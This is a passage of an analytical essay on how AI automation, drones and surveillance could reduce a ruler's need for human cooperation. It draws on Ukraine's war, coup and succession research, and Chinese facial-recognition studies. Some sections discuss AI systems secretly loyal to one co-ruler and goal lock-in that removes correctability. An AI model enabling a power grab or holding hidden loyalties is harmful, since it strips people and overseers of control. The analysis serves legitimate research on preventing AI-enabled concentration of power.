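Rulers who adopt AI will probably still need many people for some years, as oil-rich dictators and sultans with slave soldiers did, because an army could have excellent drones long before a ministry could run without clerks. To adjust a historical rate for a partly automated state, a forecaster needs a measure of how far automation has gone.

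The *substitution share*, written s, is the fraction of a ruler's need for human cooperation that AI has removed at a given time. It is 0 when he needs everyone he needed before and 1 when he needs nobody. It differs from a, the share of essential work that machines do. If machines do 80% of a state's essential work, but the people who do the other 20% can halt everything by staying home, a is 0.8 but s may be close to 0. Published figures on automation describe a, and s has to be inferred from them.

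The need covers armed force, policing, administration, production and, once a ruler has machines, their upkeep.

### Armed force

Ukraine's war with Russia is the best evidence of machines taking over soldiers' work, and Ukraine turned to them partly because it was short of people. Military Times' *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that front-line units are often at 50% to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Ukraine's defence minister said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million men were evading mobilisation. Ukraine's experience suggests that a state can keep fighting when many people withhold their help, though an elected government under invasion has little in common with a usurper.

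By the Ukrainian count in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, or 71%. Units exchange verified hits for equipment, so they have a strong reason to record every one. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* credits Ukraine's separate drone branch with 35% of hits on enemy targets, although it has only 2.5% of the army's personnel. On these figures, its members average about 21 times as many hits each as the rest of the army. But the rest of the army includes the medics, drivers and infantry that drone crews depend on.

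People still fly these drones, but each pilot can handle more than before. In Lazar's Group, a National Guard drone unit of about 1,700 people, one pilot flew three drones in February 2026, and the unit's head of operations told Military Times that the number would already be ten with more funding. By August, one operator was running a whole raid by five bombers (Mukhina 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*). At ten drones per pilot, a force of 3,000 drones would need 300 pilots instead of the 1,000 needed at three each, but it would still need its ground crews and reconnaissance teams. Ukraine estimated that Russia's drone branch had 101,000 people in April and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year (Terajima 2026, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*). So far, drone warfare has created large new groups of soldiers whose cooperation both governments need.

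In Ukraine, ground robots have taken over much of the most dangerous transport. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, so the number doubled about every four months. One Ukrainian brigade told Military Times that robots handle 70% of its front-line logistics.

Robots that fight are at an earlier stage. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes a robot with a machine gun that, according to the corps that used it, held off a Russian advance for 45 days with light maintenance and a fresh charge every two days. The commander of a robot unit said he aimed to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots this year. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold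 territory. In November, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones had defeated the attack.

Losing machines can also force a ruler to use people again. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these strikes forced Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs again. The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022, so the claimed number may be inflated. Still, a ruler who could lose his machines has to keep people in reserve to do their work, and those people can refuse.

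### Policing, offices and factories

Policing is harder to automate than combat because police usually want to take their targets alive and keep everyone else at work. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 from live facial recognition in the street, with software flagging faces and officers making the arrests.

Cheap AI could let a state pursue many more people. Forethought points out that governments often don't use all their legal powers because they lack the staff, so AI workers could help a leader enforce the law selectively against his opponents. But unless machines also ran the courts and prisons, he would need more judges and guards to handle the extra cases.

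In office work, what AI can do has grown faster than what organisations use it for. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every 16 months. Both measures have risen since. Firms need time to reorganise their work, check what the systems produce and decide who answers for mistakes. Ministries face the same problems, and the law often specifies which official must sign. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the system depends on the engineers who maintain it.

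AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between automating tasks and automating jobs. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, they gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap, or the respondents may have thought that most jobs would still need a person for a few tasks that are hard to automate. They would probably give earlier dates now.

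Automation of physical work is further behind. The American firm Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or about 72 an hour at one step in making a car. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots would be cheaper than workers in most countries, but Forethought expects that making them able to do the work will take significant technical progress.

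### Keeping the machines running

The suppliers and engineers an automating ruler depends on could hurt him at different speeds. If power workers walk out, a data centre stops when its generators run out of fuel. Drones and robots that nobody repairs wear out over weeks or months. Chips last for years, so a ruler with a good stockpile could survive a long embargo. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so he could not easily replace these suppliers, and he could not order Taiwanese or Dutch engineers to work for him.

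Ukraine has already had a supplier refuse to support an attack. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, says he turned down an emergency request in 2022 to activate it as far as Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet, because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. In July 2025, a Starlink fault interrupted communications along the entire front for about two and a half hours.

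Machines also break down in ways that require people to improvise. Military Times reports that when temperatures at the front fell to minus 20 degrees last winter and batteries died in mid-flight, Ukrainian troops coated their drones in lard.

In 2026, s is still low for every state, because people fly the drones, make the arrests, sign the papers and repair the robots. Opinions differ about how s would rise.

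### How dependence falls as machines take over

One view is that dependence falls in proportion to automation, so that s = a. A ruler who replaces half of his soldiers and officials has half as many people who might refuse an order or warn his opponents. Each time he needs fewer helpers, he could also try something that fewer people would tolerate.

The opposing view is that dependence hardly falls at all until machines take over the last essential role, so that s stays near 0 until a reaches 1. The economist Michael Kremer worked out the underlying idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of production, also called weak-link production, output is the product of the quality of every step:

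Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q ranges from 0, when the step fails, to 1, when it goes perfectly. If any q is 0, output is 0.

Suppose people carry out ten steps, each with a quality of 0.9, and output is the product of the ten qualities, 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If machines take over nine of the steps and do them perfectly, output rises to 0.9. A strike at the tenth step stops all output, so the ruler would lose 0.35 before automation and 0.9 after it, about two and a half times as much.

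How closely a state resembles this model depends on the period considered. An army can't fight for a day without ammunition, but it can fight for a month without payroll clerks. Over ten years, most functions of a state are essential. The resemblance also depends on whether the ruler has spare workers. If machines have left only one team that he can't do without, he has the resources to train a second team and play the two off against each other.

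### Ten functions and the chance of a refusal

The two views can be compared with an example. Suppose a ruler needs ten functions, the people in each have a 5% chance of refusing him in a crisis, and one refusal is enough to defeat him. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose machines take over eight of the functions and, for simplicity, always obey. The chance of a refusal in the other two is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

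The substitution share can be read from these figures as the proportion by which the chance of a refusal has fallen:

s = 1 − (chance of a refusal now ÷ chance before automation)

| Case | Functions left to people | Chance that each refuses | Chance of at least one refusal | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 | 5% | 40% | 0 |
| Eight automated, the rest hand-picked for loyalty | 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.90 |
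| Eight automated, the rest unchanged | 2 | 5% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Eight automated, the rest harder to replace | 2 | 15% | 28% | 0.31 |
| Eight automated, the rest nearly irreplaceable | 2 | 22.6% | 40% | 0 |
| All automated | 0 | – | 0% | 1 |

If the remaining people refuse as rarely as before, the proportional view is nearly right, since s is 0.76 when a is 0.8. For the weak-link view to hold, their chance of refusing would have to rise more than fourfold, to about 23%. Which view is closer to the truth therefore depends largely on how people behave when only a few are left.

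They might refuse more often because they know the ruler can't replace them. The Janissaries who killed Osman II believed he was about to replace them. But a ruler can also select a small group more carefully, pay it better and watch it more closely. Some of the remaining jobs may not be hard to fill. Military Times reports that one Ukrainian drone battalion recruits foreigners and requires fluent English but no combat experience. The 15% in the table is a more natural assumption for chip engineers than for drone pilots, and the right figure for a country depends on which functions machines take over last.

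### When refusals are linked

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the groups' decisions to refuse are independent, and in a real crisis they usually are not. In Berlin in 1920, workers and officials refused to cooperate with Kapp's coup in the same week and for much the same reason.

Suppose that one crisis in ten involves an order that outrages almost everybody. Each group has a 32% chance of refusing in that crisis and a 2% chance in each of the other nine, so the average is still 5%. The chance of at least one refusal is 26% if people run ten functions and 9% if they run two. Automating eight functions therefore cuts the chance by about two thirds, compared with three quarters when refusals were independent. In the extreme case, where either all the groups refuse or none does, the chance is 5% whether people run ten functions or two, so automating eight of them doesn't reduce it.

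Automated functions can also fail together if they share a supplier. Suppose a state has ten functions, the ruler can survive losing any one but not two, and each group of people running a function has an independent 5% chance of refusing. If people run all ten, the ruler's chance of defeat is about 9%. If machines run everything except the power supply and repairs, the state is 80% automated, but the chance of defeat rises slightly to about 10%, because either remaining group can stop all the machines. If the ruler instead automated power and repairs and left two ordinary functions to people, both groups would have to refuse to defeat him, and the chance would be 0.25%. A forecaster who knows only that a state is 80% automated can't tell these last two cases apart.

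### A small force to seize power, a whole state to keep it

A plotter may not need all ten functions. Forethought argues that AI could make coups much easier long before an army is fully automated, because a few units can take a capital if the others stand aside. The weak-link argument then applies only to the functions needed to seize power.

Suppose three of the ten functions are armed force, communications and transport. When people run them, the chance of a refusal is 14%. If machines take over all three, it falls to zero, so s is 1 for the seizure. People still run the other seven functions, and the chance that at least one of those groups refuses to work for the new ruler is 30%, down from 40%. That makes s only 0.25 for ruling, the stage at which Kapp failed. 80,000 Hours thinks there might be a long path from seizing one institution, even a government, to making all the important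 decisions.

The evidence from Ukraine suggests that robots and drones could make the seizure easier in some ways and harder in others. The 28 robots attacked an enemy who had drones and was at war, whereas guards at a broadcasting station on an ordinary night would be much less prepared. Robots that can't hold a trench for long might still hold a building until morning. But loyal units would have drones too. According to the Kyiv Independent, drones can hit almost anything that moves up to 20 kilometres from the front, and a plotter in a city centre within range of a loyal drone unit would struggle to bring in supplies or reinforcements.

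No one can yet assemble such a force without people. If a unit the size of Lazar's Group could do what a brigade of 5,000 did in Berlin, the plotter would need only a third as many followers, but those 1,700 people could still refuse to take part or reveal the plot. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its present level.

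Some of Forethought's proposals would deliberately keep people in the essential roles. Each junior officer could control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large number only by going through many officers. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that armies could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave any domestic insurrection to human soldiers. People could then still refuse orders, even in an army that had automated nearly everything else. A president could try to abolish these rules, but reorganising an army's chain of command takes time, and many people would notice.

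Once in power, a ruler with automated soldiers might also depend less on the willing cooperation of everybody else. Kapp threatened strikers with death but had few troops to carry out the threat. If fear of the machines halved the chance of refusal in each of the seven human functions, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one refusal would be 16%, and s would be 0.6 although machines did only three tenths of the work. Automating force first could therefore reduce dependence faster than the proportional view implies. The size of the effect depends on the kind of work, since guards can see whether a docker is lifting crates but may not notice an engineer deliberately doing a repair badly.

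## Splits inside a small ruling group

A ruler who has automated most of his state may still have partners who expect a share of power, such as the officers who helped him take the capital and the ministers who kept the government funded. Insiders like these have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. How long an AI-assisted regime lasts therefore depends on whether the partners would still fall out and whether the ruler could ever do without them.

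### Bargains that nobody enforces

Most dictators don't control enough resources to govern alone, so they agree to share power with a group of notables (Boix and Svolik 2009). If a dictator cheats them, they can't sue as business partners could, because a court strong enough to enforce the agreement would limit the powers that he and his allies want to monopolise.

In Svolik's model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the dictator can use his position to take power from the allies in his ruling coalition, and they may try to deter him by threatening a coup. Some dictatorships stay *contested*, meaning that the allies can still carry out the threat. Others become *established* because the dictator has gathered so much power that the allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

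This kind of deterrence is unstable. An ally who fears a purge has a reason to strike first, and the dictator, knowing this, has a reason to purge allies who have done nothing. Magaloni, in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator who can't credibly promise to treat loyal friends well is always in danger of being overthrown, and that parties and elections can make his promises more believable. For example, an official who expects the party to promote him in five years risks losing that promotion if he plots today.

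### The price of loyalty

Small coalitions often hold together anyway because, in selectorate theory, a defector's chance of a lasting place with the challenger is only W/S, the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. That chance sets the price of loyalty. Suppose the state yields R a year to hand out, and an ally values next year's income at δ times this year's. The challenger offers the ally a full share, R/W, for the first year but promises nothing after that. In this simplified version of the theory, the ruler keeps the ally if he pays him x a year, where

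x/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δx/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of staying, and the right side is the value of defecting. If W is tiny compared with S, the last term is close to zero, and the ruler needs to pay each supporter only about (1 − δ)R/W. When δ is 0.9, he can keep all of them loyal with about a tenth of the budget and spend the rest as he likes.

If AI let a ruler manage with ten allies instead of a hundred, his total spending on them would stay the same, but each ally would receive ten times as much and would lose ten times as much by falling from favour. Members of a smaller coalition therefore have more reason to stay loyal to a ruler they trust, but also more reason to act against one who seems about to drop them.

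Illness also raises the price of loyalty. If the ruler has a chance d of dying each year, and his allies expect to lose their places when he does, he has to pay each of them (1 − δ(1 − d))R/W. At a 30% yearly chance of death, these payments take 37% of the budget, compared with 10% with no risk of death.

### Beria and Khrushchev

After Stalin died in March 1953, a handful of men shared power in the Soviet Union. One of them, Lavrenty Beria, ran the ministry that controlled the police, the security service and many thousands of troops. On 26 June, his colleagues in the Presidium, the Communist Party's top committee, had Marshal Georgy Zhukov and about a dozen officers arrest him at a meeting. Beria's men guarded the Kremlin, so the officers waited until night to smuggle him out. The army moved tanks into Moscow in case his ministry's troops tried to free him. A court sentenced him to death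 in December, and a general shot him the same day.

In June 1957, most of the Presidium tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev, who by then led the party. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that, and Zhukov, now defence minister, used military planes to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Four months later, Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov. Nothing obliged him to reward Zhukov for his help, and Zhukov could presumably have used the same power against him.

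Leonid Brezhnev and his fellow plotters were better prepared in October 1964. They summoned Khrushchev from his holiday on the Black Sea, and the head of the KGB, who had joined them, met him at the airport. The Presidium criticised him for two days until he agreed to retire. No troops fought, and few people in Moscow knew that anything was happening.

AI that replaced soldiers and officials would have changed little in 1964, when the plotters against Khrushchev needed one another's votes and control of his guards. It could have mattered more in 1953, when Beria's colleagues needed the army to counter his troops. The Soviet regime outlasted both splits by decades. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) counts eight leaders in the Soviet Union's 69 years and says insiders forced out two of them, Khrushchev and his predecessor, Georgy Malenkov. Splits of this kind threatened the leader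 more than the regime.

### Several people in charge of the machines

Suppose five people run a state, and each commands a fifth of an army of obedient machines. A quarrel among them could turn violent faster than it would with human troops. Soldiers who hesitate to fire on other soldiers give their leaders time to bargain. Obedient machines would fire without that delay, and whoever struck first might destroy or capture the others' forces before they could respond. The winner would also gain more, because they would not need to win over the losers' followers.

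The five might instead build machines that obey only orders backed by a majority of them. Beria's ministry troops would not have protected him under that rule, because three members could expel the other two with a single order. The expulsions might stop once three members remain. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have shown why three rulers of nearly equal power can be stable when a majority decides. Any two could expel the third, but the slightly stronger of the two could then expel the other, so the weaker one refuses to help.

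Malenkov helped Khrushchev remove Beria and lost his own post as premier twenty months later. He may have misjudged Khrushchev, or thought Beria so dangerous that he had to take the risk.

AI might also enforce agreements between dictators and their allies, who have no court to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. Five co-rulers, for example, could have systems that divide revenue by a fixed formula and refuse any order to arrest a member. The risk of a split would then fall sharply without anybody gaining sole control. But the strongest of the five would have the least to gain from such a system, and the others would have to trust whoever built it. Co-rulers are most likely to accept it early, before anybody knows who will become the strongest.

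### From shared to sole control

Forethought argues that a coup leader who started with human supporters could later replace all of them, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems and then act as he wished. He would no longer need to share power to keep support. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) describe such power-sharing as a necessity for rulers in recent research on dictatorship. Forethought seems right about where he could end up, but he would have to replace his allies while they could still remove him.

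Each time the ruler replaces an ally, the remaining allies become weaker, so they have a reason to act before he replaces more. Suppose an ally values a safe share of power at 5, winning a fight against the ruler at 10 and losing at 0. He has a 40% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 4. If he waits and the ruler stops replacing allies, he keeps his 5. If he waits and the ruler continues, his chance falls to 20%, and fighting is worth only 2. He should wait only if he thinks the ruler is at least two-thirds likely to stop. A ruler who has already replaced several allies will find it hard to convince him of that.

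The number of allies also matters, because if one determined person is enough to stop the ruler, each may hope that somebody else will take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n allies each gain b when somebody acts, and whoever acts loses c, the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)) when everybody reasons alike. If c is 30% of b, that chance is 26% with ten allies but only 9% with two. So the last steps to sole control may be the hardest, because the remaining partners can't leave the job to others.

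Rulers have defeated rivals inside a small ruling group one after another without AI. In the 1920s, Stalin sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had pushed Bukharin out as well. He also controlled appointments throughout the party, so his rivals' supporters lost their jobs before the rivals did.

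AI could make Stalin's method faster, since training a new system takes less time than promoting a generation of officials. It could also hide the process. If the army's machines appeared to obey all five co-rulers but secretly obeyed one, the other four would have no warning and no reason to strike. This would be the kind of secret loyalty Forethought describes, but used against fellow conspirators instead of the state. People who had just used AI to seize power would surely be alert to this, though, and each could insist that his own experts inspect the machines.

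A ruler who tries to move from shared to sole control therefore takes that risk only once or a few times, so a forecaster should treat it as a one-off chance of failure rather than as part of the yearly hazard. Many rulers would never try, since a share of a secure regime is already worth a great deal.

### When one person holds everything

Once a single person commands all the machines and needs no human allies, no ruling group is left to split, but the regime's survival depends heavily on his health. When Stalin had his stroke on 1 March 1953, his frightened guards waited for hours before they entered his room. His colleagues could take over the government within days because they already ran its ministries. After António Salazar had a brain haemorrhage in 1968, Portugal's president appointed a new prime minister, and the regime continued for almost six more years. If a sole ruler's machines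 obeyed nobody else, no minister could give orders in his place, and anybody who could imitate his commands might take control of the state.

Coups have removed few long-ruling dictators, and regimes have usually survived when a dictator died in office. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data on dictators who held power for at least 20 years and were in office after the Cold War, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and 10% to coups. These leaders had already survived the early years, when rivals are most dangerous, so the figures don't show that a new dictator is likely to die in office. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor also studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the following year in 87% of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) put the share at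 about 80% for personalist regimes.

Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of cases in the year of a dictator's death, compared with 32% when dictators left in other ways. The comparison exaggerates how much a dictator's death reduces the risk of a coup, because many of the coups in the second group removed the dictator.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that regimes survive a leader's death because the elite has a strong incentive to agree on a successor who will protect its privileges. A sole ruler has no such elite. If each ruler holds power for 30 years, a regime has to survive three deaths in a century. Its chance of surviving all three is 66% if the survival rate per death is 87%, and 51% if the rate is 80%. If the lack of an elite cut the rate to 50%, the chance would be 13%.

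### Heirs, human and artificial

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, describe two problems of succession. If a ruler has no known successor, the elite can't unite behind anybody and expects a struggle, so its members have less reason to stay loyal as he ages. If he names an heir, he gives somebody both the motive and the means to overthrow him, which is called the crown-prince problem. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems, because everybody knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

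Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| Succession rule | Monarchs deposed | Average reign | Deposition hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% |
| Election, usually by nobles | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0% |
| Seniority, in which brothers inherit first | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3% |

The hazards in the last column are the share deposed divided by the average reign. Some of the gap could exist because stronger kings were able to impose primogeniture. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared each country only with itself, the hazard under primogeniture was still about 66% lower than under election. Kings depended on nobles under all these rules, so a clear and patient heir seems to have cut the insider hazard to about a third without reducing that dependence.

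Successions also substantially raised the risk of civil war. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) measured this using monarchs' natural deaths in 28 states over 800 years, since nobody could have timed those deaths for political reasons. It also found that civil wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

An AI system instructed to carry on the ruler's aims would be less likely than a human heir to seize power early. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go much further in *AGI and lock-in*, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual work a person can) would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

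Unlike a dynasty of human heirs, a regime that stores its founding instructions digitally can check the copies against one another and correct errors. Suppose it keeps nine copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and once a year restores all of them to the version that most copies share. The instructions would be lost only if at least five copies were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years if the failures were independent.

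Even if a ruler's instructions are preserved, machines may not follow them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could assure other states that it will not use AI against their sovereignty, points out that steering AI behaviour is already difficult and would presumably be harder across many generations of systems. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the ruler's aims, those aims would have a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. The ruler could avoid this risk by never replacing the system, but a rival state with newer AI might then defeat his state. For this reason, the longest-lasting case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a global government that faces no competition from other states.

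Locking in an AI system's goals would also make any mistake in the ruler's instructions permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the ability to modify those goals is often considered necessary for preventing accidents, and a lock-in mechanism would deliberately suppress it. If the ruler kept that ability, anyone else who gained access to it would be in a position to replace him, as a crown prince is.

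Announcing an AI heir could itself split the ruling group. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz mention that many observers trace the elite unrest before Hosni Mubarak's fall in Egypt to his plan to hand power to his son, and that the Zimbabwean army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing the way for his wife to succeed him. Allies who rejected a relative as heir would hardly accept an AI that could rule without them. An AI heir is therefore practical mainly for a ruler who already has sole control or who can keep the plan secret.

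The case for lock-in is also recent. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* describes its writer's own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued the case in far more detail, but no one has built a system that pursued a fixed goal for even a decade. Forecasters should therefore give lock-in some weight without treating it as the expected outcome.

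### How much of the insider hazard survives

The illustrative regime used earlier has an insider hazard of 3.3% a year. Coup data from Albrecht and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of that hazard would remain under shared control. Their success rates imply about 146 successful coups by officers in the political elite and 83 by combat officers outside it, so elite officers carried out about 64% of these coups. Elite plotters would probably keep some authority over the machines, while combat officers would lose their troops, which suggests that about two thirds of the hazard would remain. It could be as low as half, since some elite plots also needed many soldiers. It could also rise to 1.3 times the old level if the end of popular revolt gave allies less reason to stick together and the first to strike could take all the power.

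Under sole control, the danger comes mostly from the ruler's death. One death every 30 years is about 3.3% a year, about the same as the insider hazard, so the share of that hazard that remains is roughly the chance that a death ends the regime. That chance was about 20% in past personalist regimes. It might be 50% for a regime with no elite to choose a successor, and 10% if an AI heir worked well. A middle value of 30% seems reasonable.

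| | Share of insider hazard kept | Insider hazard | Total hazard | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 0.65 (0.5 to 1.3) | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6% (0.7% to 10%) |
| Sole control | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 18% (10% to 36%) |

Both rows assume that AI has ended removals by the public and left the 0.7% from other causes unchanged. Neither includes the risk that the ruler loses control of the AI itself. If that risk were 2% a year, the invented figure used earlier, the regime under sole control would have about a 2% chance of lasting a century.

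A ruler also has to gain sole control before he can benefit from it. If he had a 60% chance of removing his partners and the regime collapsed whenever he failed, the regime would have about an 11% chance of lasting a century from the moment he tried. That is higher than the 6% under shared control, but it would be lower if his chance of success were below about one in three.

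## The dictator's information problem and AI surveillance

A ruler can act against hostile partners, officers or citizens only if he knows who they are. The *information problem* is that he struggles to learn what subjects and subordinates think, because they are afraid to tell him. AI surveillance could ease this problem and help a regime last longer, even if machines replaced no soldiers or clerks.

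The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the *dictator's dilemma* in 1998. Repression frightens people into silence, so a dictator who represses more learns less about how many people are discontented and may end up less secure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines this dilemma and how dictators might resolve it. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) mentions two partial remedies, petition systems and opinion polls whose results only officials may read. These let a government learn what people think without letting people learn what others think.

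### Hidden preferences and sudden revolutions

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody because people had hidden their opinions. In his account, people who dislike a regime pretend to support it, which he called preference falsification, until enough others protest to make joining them safe. Each person has a threshold, the number of protesters he needs to see before he joins.

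Suppose all ten residents of a village dislike the regime. One will protest alone, two will join if they see two others protesting, and the other seven need to see three, four and so on up to nine, respectively. Only the first resident protests, and the village looks loyal. Now suppose the police beat up the brother of one of the two residents who needed to see two protesters, and that resident becomes willing to join after seeing one. He joins the first protester, the next resident sees two people and joins them, and soon all ten are in the street. An honest poll would have found all ten residents unhappy both before and after the beating.

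A government that could identify the resident willing to protest alone could arrest him and prevent the uprising. But the other nine would be as ready to join a protest as before, and the village would look like one whose residents were content. A ruler can therefore use surveillance to stop an uprising without learning how close he came to one.

### Surveillance while everyone is still human

The dependence mechanism works when people refuse to cooperate, but surveillance often works earlier. If the police arrest the organisers of a march beforehand, no soldier has to decide whether to shoot at the marchers. In the late 1980s, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and 170,000 informers, or roughly one resident in sixty. The regime lasted forty years with this entirely human system.

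East Germany also shows that information is not always enough to keep a regime in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had expected the march and had thousands of police and soldiers ready, but local leaders did not order them to attack, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Better information could not have made up for officials' unwillingness to use force. Obedient machines would have supplied that force, but they would not have identified which citizens threatened the ruler.

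Few modern dictatorships copy the Stasi. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, explains that in-person surveillance damages trust and economic growth and requires a large bureaucracy whose members may threaten the dictator. Digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to hide.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, provides the best evidence on AI. It matches 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from AI firms, including about 28,000 contracts with the police and other security agencies. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led local police to increase their purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

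It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. Some weather makes unrest more likely when tension is already high elsewhere in the country, and this weather raised unrest less in prefectures whose police had bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, although the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a little over half. The reduction was about half when the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals, which makes it less likely that richer or better-run places were simply calmer.

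These figures measure unrest, which includes demands for material aid and threats to boycott as well as protests. Most of it never threatens the regime, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. If the hazard of removal by the public for the illustrative regime used earlier nevertheless fell in proportion to unrest, it would drop from 1.0% to 0.75% a year. The total hazard would fall from 5% to 4.75%, and the chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.7% to 0.9%.

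The risk of revolution may not change in proportion to the number of small protests, though. In Kuran's account, large uprisings grow out of small ones, so a police force that stops small protests could prevent a revolution altogether. But a ruler also learns about grievances from small protests, while he can still deal with them easily. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, since the data cover seven years of a single regime that did not fall.

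### Finding the few who would start a protest

Xu studies what a government does before a protest starts. He distinguishes radicals, who would start one, from the larger number of moderates who might join. A government that can't tell them apart has to keep the moderates content with public services that benefit everybody. If it can identify the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing those services.

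China's Golden Shield Project provided a test. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted his local police, who went to stop him. The second phase added street cameras in three waves. Because counties got these systems at different times, Xu could compare changes in counties with them to changes in counties without them.

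After the first phase, counties with completed systems spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method. The second phase's cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, against an average of 0.13. The surveillance counties also raised welfare and agricultural spending by less than other counties did. This shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the cost of policing does not fully explain it.

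Xu's results suggest that a government can lose a reason to treat people well even while it still needs them all as workers and taxpayers, because it no longer has to buy off everybody to prevent an uprising.

Some of Xu's evidence is weaker. He counts grain and cotton harvests among the signs of public provision, but a bad harvest can have many causes. The gap in political prisoners between counties with and without the new cameras had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. If dissidents did learn to hide, the cameras would become less useful to the regime over time.

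Cruder tools can also work when they reveal individual preferences. Xu cites Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and distributed the list through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program. The earnings of the voters it identified as his opponents later fell by 5%. The human officials who used the list could have ignored it, but without it they would not have known whom to punish.

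### Language models as censors and detectives

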